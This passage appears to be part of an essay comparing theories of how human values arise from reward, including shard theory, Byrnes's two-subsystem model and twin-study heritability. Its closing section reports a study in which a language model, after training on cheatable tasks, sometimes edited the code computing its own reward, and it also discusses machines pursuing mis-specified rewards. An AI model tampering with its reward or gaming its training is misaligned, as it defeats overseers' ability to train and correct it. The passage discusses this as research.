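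If the theory is right, the mathematician has no single value called "truth." She may have one influence that draws her to an unfinished proof, another that makes her want a certain colleague's respect, and a third that is active only when she is in front of a blackboard. She could be careful about evidence at work but believe any rumour she hears about her neighbours.

The theory also applies when people can foresee how their own values would change. Udell describes someone who turns down a place at a top-ranked law school because going there would feed a selfish streak she dislikes. Similarly, most people know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry, but avoid it because they can see that as addicts they would neglect everything they now care about. Their present concerns guide the decision, not the reward they would get afterwards. Udell compares this to negotiation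 between shards, though the explanation requires only that several learned concerns affect one decision.

A defender of the theory offered a similar explanation of curiosity in an online discussion. People may learn to try new things because doing so has often turned out well, then become more selective after some experiments change them for the worse. This would explain why someone is curious about mathematics and art but not about trying a life of crime. The explanation is plausible for adult tastes, but it does little to explain why the three-day-old monkey kept looking out of its box.

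Udell also admits that the theory struggles to explain how adults get better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. A crude circuit that strengthens whatever happened in the last half-minute shouldn't improve as a person gets wiser. Udell thinks problems of this kind might well refute the theory. The theory also provides no way to count shards or find them in a brain, so it's easy to invent one for any behaviour after the fact.

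### What genes can detect

Shard theory assumes that innate rewards are crude. Turner defends this assumption in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Engineers who train a neural network can't predict where in the network its concept of a tree will form, and Turner thinks genes are limited in the same way with a brain. A person's concept of death depends on what she has learned, and the cells that represent it probably differ from one person to the next, so genes can't specify a circuit that makes her afraid whenever she thinks about death. He draws the same conclusion about circuits that would detect thoughts of family, of cheating on a partner, or of someone else's higher status.

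The nerve cells that carry signals from the senses are in predictable places, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces from the cells of the retina. The detector could then trigger a reward.

Turner uses the case of people blind from birth to answer the objection that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone, since people all learn to recognise edges, then shapes, then other people. The areas of blind people's brains take on quite different functions, so a circuit tied to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Blind people still care about others, so either such a circuit doesn't exist or it isn't the main reason people care.

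Turner estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had found a way around the obstacle. He raised it to about 8% for several interesting kinds of thought after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%. These figures reflect his confidence rather than a calculation.

Readers of the essay suggested two ways around this problem. Long before animals had large brains, their bodies regulated hunger, reproduction and responses to danger. Evolution could have linked new learning systems to these older regulatory systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, without having to find any concept in the cortex. Turner accepted much of this but didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to specify.

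The other suggestion uses a simple detector as a temporary guide. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and learns to recognise her in detail. After that it no longer needs the detector. Its genes therefore don't have to describe its particular mother. Because the detector is simple, a duckling that hatches in front of a person may follow the person instead.

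Imprinting shows that genes can reliably produce a concern for something they can't specify. Turner's argument is therefore good evidence against a genetically built detector for abstract thoughts, but much weaker evidence against an evolved tendency to acquire particular values. He argues only against the detector, but his list of examples makes it easy to read him as arguing against both.

Turner's argument also has a consequence for curiosity that he doesn't draw. If he is right, no innate circuit could detect that the mathematician has understood a theorem about primes. But a circuit might be able to detect a fall in prediction errors, because that is a change in how the brain's learning machinery is working, and genes build that machinery. A reward for such a fall could apply to any subject, including ones that didn't exist when it evolved. So an innate reward for finding things out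 may be easier for genes to specify than one for helping one's cousins.

### Reward as reinforcer and reward as goal

Many textbooks describe a reinforcement learner as trying to maximise its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this confuses what reward does to a learner with what the learner wants. Turner would say that a learner seeks reward itself only if it would reliably choose reward over the thing that usually brings it. Such a learner would, for example, rather get the reward of eating pizza without any pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward.

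He limits his claim to a family of methods called model-free policy gradients. The learner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it doesn't predict what its actions will lead to. After each action, the simplest of these methods changes the policy as follows:

Δθ = α · r · ∇log π

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate. ∇log π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely.

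Suppose a student spends each evening either working on a proof or watching television. Her policy has one parameter, θ, and she works with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient ∇log π is 1 − p if she works and −p if she watches television. When θ is 0, she works half the time. The table shows how one evening of work changes her policy with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Reward for the evening's work | Change in θ | New probability of working |
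|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 62% |

The reward affects how much the policy changes and is then discarded. Nothing in the parameters θ records that there was a reward or how large it was, so a learner of this kind needn't represent reward at all.

Turner applies this to a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone". If she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the signal would have strengthened that thought instead, and she might gradually have come to pursue reward. But she needn't have been thinking about reward at all. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish away in a blue room could learn to care about blue walls, though few people expect that.

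Turner also disputes the argument that training should produce learners that want reward because it favours learners that get a lot of it. Suppose a learner gets a reward only when it reaches the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there. Training then equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the exit and wanting to reach red things, because all three produce the same behaviour. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success as such.

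There are also mathematical proofs that certain methods eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs rarely hold outside simple problems. Some proofs require the learner to try everything, which would soon kill a person.

### When a planner predicts reward

Turner's critics think the class of learners he chose tells us little about people. As *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of algorithms do aim at reward. Many of them plan by predicting the results of each possible action, estimating the reward each result would bring, and choosing the action with the highest total. A planner that predicts a reward of 1 from a proof and 10 from a drug takes the drug, even if it has never taken it before. People plan too, so the formula for Δθ leaves out something important about them.

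The claim can fail even when restricted to simple methods. A learner trained with the formula above can become a planner if planning earns reward in training. The training method still only adjusts θ, but θ may come to contain a procedure for predicting and pursuing reward.

This reply shows that a trained learner can pursue reward but not that it will. Whether it does depends largely on what it predicts when it plans. One planner might predict the reward signal itself. Another might have learned that insight is worth 1 and praise 0.5, and score plans by how much of each it expects them to bring. The two make the same choices until someone offers them a way to produce the signal without insight or praise, which the second planner scores at 0.

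Turner concedes that some people pursue reward strongly and that many do so weakly. He thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over eating it without pleasure. This is a substantial concession to the hedonist, but the choice may depend on the value involved, since the same person might refuse the pleasure of a proof if it came without the proof.

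### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work influenced shard theory, gives a more definite account that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts life with no useful knowledge and acquires it from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It contains the circuits for hunger, pain, sex and other drives, and sends signals that train the learning subsystem.

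Byrnes thinks the cortex starts without knowledge but has large-scale wiring fixed by genes, which influences which kinds of pattern each region is likely to learn. He also thinks the innate drives are intricate. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections in the brain, so there can't be a separate gene for each of a person's tastes. For example, Byrnes likes a certain river. His genes may have contributed to this by shaping his general sense of what is beautiful, but experience could also have an effect, since he would like the river more if he had had his first kiss there.

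The steering subsystem has to influence thoughts whose content it can't read. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors. Genes determine what each predictor is trained to forecast, such as a sweet taste or a need to flinch, and experience determines which thoughts set it off. Take the mathematician on her way to work:

1. Her cortex produces the thought "I'll try the new lemma this morning."
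2. Predictors estimate what usually follows thoughts like this one, such as tiredness, a colleague's approval or the satisfaction of curiosity.
3. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with the present state of her body and sends back a signal that makes the thought attractive or unattractive.
4. If the thought is attractive, she keeps it and acts on it. If not, another thought replaces it.
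5. What actually happens corrects the predictors.

She can therefore pursue the lemma without thinking about reward, as Turner says, while a forecast related to reward still influences each decision, as his critics say.

Byrnes includes curiosity among the innate drives. He also points out that a capable planner would seek information even without such a drive, because information helps with almost any goal. A person can have both sources of curiosity. Planning gives people no reason to seek information they know is useless, as in the lotteries with early results, so seeking it suggests an innate drive, although a habit acquired from seeking useful information could also explain it.

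### Values as forecasts, as concepts and as something to discover

A simpler account of learned values uses only the theory of secondary reward. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow each situation. On this account, human values are the critic's estimates. The mathematician values truth in the sense that her critic gives high estimates to situations in which she is finding things out.

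The critic account fits the recordings from dopamine cells well and makes firm predictions about how values rise and fall. But it oddly counts some values as mistakes. The man who expected to love his childhood chocolate bar made a wrong forecast. If a woman stays loyal to a friend who no longer makes her happy, it seems strange to say she has made the same kind of error.

Another account gives language the main role. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mostly verbal concepts, held in the cortex as webs of associations that include good or bad feelings. People learn them largely as they learn the rest of their language, by absorbing patterns without reward. Reward then helps connect these concepts to behaviour. A schoolgirl could learn from books that rigour is admirable years before a rigorous proof gave her any satisfaction. The essay says that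 it goes well beyond established science and is probably wrong in many details. The account can't explain curiosity in monkeys or eight-month-old babies, who have no such concepts, but it could explain why adults in one culture value theorems and those in another value genealogies.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reverse the usual relation between reward and value. They think people don't fully know their own values and treat reward as evidence about them. On this view, someone who tries the cello and loves it learns something about what she cares about, as well as having her behaviour strengthened.

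A made-up calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the mathematician is 80% confident that she really cares about number theory, and thinks the chance of a dull year is 30% if she does and 60% if she doesn't. After one dull year, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. A second lowers it to 50%. But if she learns that she was ill throughout both years, and that the illness would have made anything dull, those years no longer count as evidence and she can return to 80%.

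This account fits how people talk about their lives, and it explains how a depressed mathematician can feel nothing when a proof works and still care whether it's true. But evidence has to be evidence of something, so if values are neither the reward signals nor a person's beliefs about her values, the theory must explain what makes those beliefs true. Reward also strengthens habits in animals that presumably have no beliefs about their own values, so it must do more than provide evidence.

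### The heritability of values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He argued that if all people start with the same few crude rewards and develop their values through experience, differences in those values should come mostly from differences in upbringing and culture, but twin studies find that they do not.

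Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A simple way to estimate heritability is to double the difference between the two kinds of twins:

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Each r is the correlation between twins on some trait. Suppose the correlation for interest in politics is 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal ones. Heritability is then 0.4. The shared family environment, which makes twins alike regardless of their genes, accounts for 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

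Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the shared family environment usually had little effect. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4. Religious and moral values are also heritable, as is the personality trait of openness, which includes a taste for new experiences. In animals, the average heritability of behaviour, including exploration, was 0.24.

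He also argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience then takes over. The heritability of intelligence instead rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

These results are strong, but heritability is easy to misread. A figure of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation between people in the population studied, not that genes determine 40% of anyone's politics. Most such studies compare people within a single culture, so they can't measure how much that culture affects everyone in it. If every child in a country learned to revere the same prophet, the reverence could be entirely learned and still not appear in the figures as an environmental effect. The formula also relies on the assumptions that identical twins aren't treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the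 trait, and that parents don't choose each other for similar values. People often marry someone who shares their politics, which makes their fraternal twins more alike genetically and biases the simple estimate.

Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50%. He said that shard theory describes how genes influence values and doesn't predict that the influence is small. People's reward circuitry can differ. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selection, which suggests that foxes inherit different reactions to people. Turner made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors can hardly have evolved a faculty for algebra. Genes could affect it by changing how quickly some part of the brain learns.

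Byrnes thinks his theory predicts the rise in heritability with age. A child knows only the activities and ideas her family shows her. As an adult she has met many more, and can settle on those that suit her innate drives. Suppose identical twins both find patterns unusually rewarding, and grow up in different families, neither with any interest in mathematics. At eight, one collects stamps and the other plays football. At 25 they may both be mathematicians. In a twin study, this would correctly count as a genetic influence, although the twins inherited the drive to find patterns rather than an interest in mathematics itself.

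Miller also thought the genome argument rested on a misunderstanding. He argued that genes don't have to read a finished organ to build it, or evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina. Pope answered that the argument is about a different step. Genes can build a brain that will learn the concept of death, but it's hard for them to build a fixed circuit that will later find this concept in the brain. Pope seems to be right. Miller has the better case when he says that development can rely on regular features of the world. If nearly all children grow up with gravity, faces and relatives, genes and these shared experiences can together produce reliable values, and calling the result "learned" may discourage people from asking why it evolved.

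Heritability therefore refutes only a version of shard theory in which everyone has the same rewards, and Pope and Turner say they don't hold that version. It can't distinguish between the remaining accounts, because in all of them genes can affect how rewarding things are or how people learn. A better test would be to study how genes come to affect people's interests. If a gene makes people more interested in science, researchers could check whether it also strengthens their response to new information before they have heard of science.

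### When the insights stop, or a device replaces them

The accounts' predictions differ more clearly in two unusual situations. In one, number theory stops giving the mathematician any reward. In the other, someone offers her a safe device that triggers her reward signal as often as she likes, without her doing any mathematics. The entries below are inferences from each account, except for the shard theory entries about refusing a device, which closely follow Turner and Udell.

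| Account | The reward stops | The device is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Her interest lasts until other activities displace it | She refuses, because connecting would serve none of her present values |
| A planner that seeks the reward signal | She leaves once she expects no more reward | She connects |
| Byrnes | Her predictors adjust and the interest fades, unless another drive supports it | It depends on how she feels about the idea now |
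| Learned critic | Her interest fades as fast as the critic learns | She is indifferent until she has tried it, then wants it |
| Verbal concepts | She still calls number theory worthwhile but works on it less | She refuses if she thinks of the device as fake or shameful |
| Reward as evidence | She gradually concludes that she doesn't care about it, unless something else explains the dullness | She refuses, because a signal she would get anyway tells her nothing |

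Shard theory's entry for what happens when the reward stops depends on the policy formula. Suppose the student's θ has reached 2, so that she works on 88% of evenings, and the proof then stops being rewarding. With r at 0, θ does not change, so an unrewarded evening leaves her habit as it was. The habit weakens only if something else brings reward. If television gives her a reward of 0.2, each evening she spends on it lowers θ by about 0.09. On average, it would take nearly four months before she was again working on half of evenings. A critic with the same learning rate would lose more than 99% of its estimate after seven unrewarded evenings.

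This would fit much of Allport's view, since a motive could persist without reward or any forecast of reward, just because nothing had changed it. The motive wouldn't be permanent, though, and the prediction depends on using the simplest formula, which Pope and Turner don't claim the brain follows.

Experiments on extinction, in which researchers stop giving the reward, mostly favour the critic, because the behaviour usually fades fairly quickly. The animals usually have little else to do, so competition from other rewards can't easily explain the loss. But the simple critic doesn't predict the partial recovery after a break, because its lowered estimate should stay low. Perhaps the animal keeps the old tendency and learns a new one that suppresses the old one in that situation, which is closer to the picture of several influences that depend on context.

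The salt experiment, in which rats that were short of salt for the first time approached a lever they had learned to avoid, is harder to explain for all the accounts that rely on stored values. A shard built from disgusting experiences or a stored forecast should have kept the rats away. Byrnes's account explains the result well. The rats' predictors had learned that the lever meant a salty taste, and the steering subsystem responded favorably to that same forecast once it registered a lack of salt. A planner could do the same if it could predict that salt would now be rewarding. The stored-value accounts could add the state of the body to what they represent, but they would still have to explain how the rats coped with a state they had never been in.

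No one has shown that curiosity works like this. In an analogous experiment, people would first learn that a source always gives dull answers, and those answers would then become relevant to a question they had just begun to care about. If they went back to the source at once, their interest would depend on their current question, not on a stored value for the source. Everyday life suggests they would, since people who have ignored a railway timetable for years read it eagerly on the day they need a train.

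Refusals of the experience machine fit the accounts on which people judge a future by their present values. They count against the simplest planner, which should connect as soon as it believes the offer. Turner would say that a person who cares about her dogs can see that they would go unfed if she connected. But many refusals had other causes, such as misreading the story or preferring the familiar. The machine also offers convincing experiences of proving theorems, whereas the device offers only the signal, so a mathematician who would hesitate over the machine might turn down the device immediately.

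People who refuse an imagined reward machine might choose differently after trying one. Rats that could stimulate their own brains pressed the lever again and again without needing to understand beforehand what it did. Turner accepts that a learner who finds such a device early, before it has other values or can foresee the consequences, may get hooked. He compares this to keeping cocaine away from small children. The rats' behavior is therefore compatible with people's refusal of imagined machines. A person can sincerely refuse a reward in advance and still be unable to give it up once she has had it, which is hard to explain if her values and her reward signals are the same thing.

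### What these authors conclude about AI

Turner concludes that engineers should ask which habits of thought each reward strengthens, rather than look for a reward that would be safe to maximise. He also thinks a trained system is unlikely to seize control of its own reward unless its training specifically encouraged thoughts of doing so. Udell is hopeful for a related reason. If training produces many values, a system might acquire some human ones along with stranger ones, so partly successful training would still be worth something.

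Gwern's side argues that a language model may know how to pursue its reward before anyone starts rewarding it, because it learns from human writing, which is full of people who plan and scheme for rewards. Byrnes expects future systems with designs closer to the brain's to plan for rewards too, and thinks that how to choose their innate drives is an unsolved problem. He adds that a programmer could in principle do something like read a system's thoughts and set off its reward signals at will, which a parent can't do with a child.

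In a 2024 experiment at the company Anthropic, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although it had never practised this. A comparable model without the training never did it in 100,000 attempts. Training can therefore lead a model to pursue the reward signal, as Turner's critics say. But this was rare, and it followed training that had rewarded cheating, which is the path Turner describes.

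Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the rewards people write for machines often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. They give a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads a machine to do badly by the person's real goals. A programmer who rewards a machine research assistant for every paper it reads, because reading usually leads to understanding, may get one that reads without end. Mill's miser likewise treated money as an end, and if the theory of secondary reward is right, people routinely do the same with other means. People can sometimes notice that a means has stopped serving its purpose, but a machine that maximises a fixed reward has no reason to stop pursuing it.
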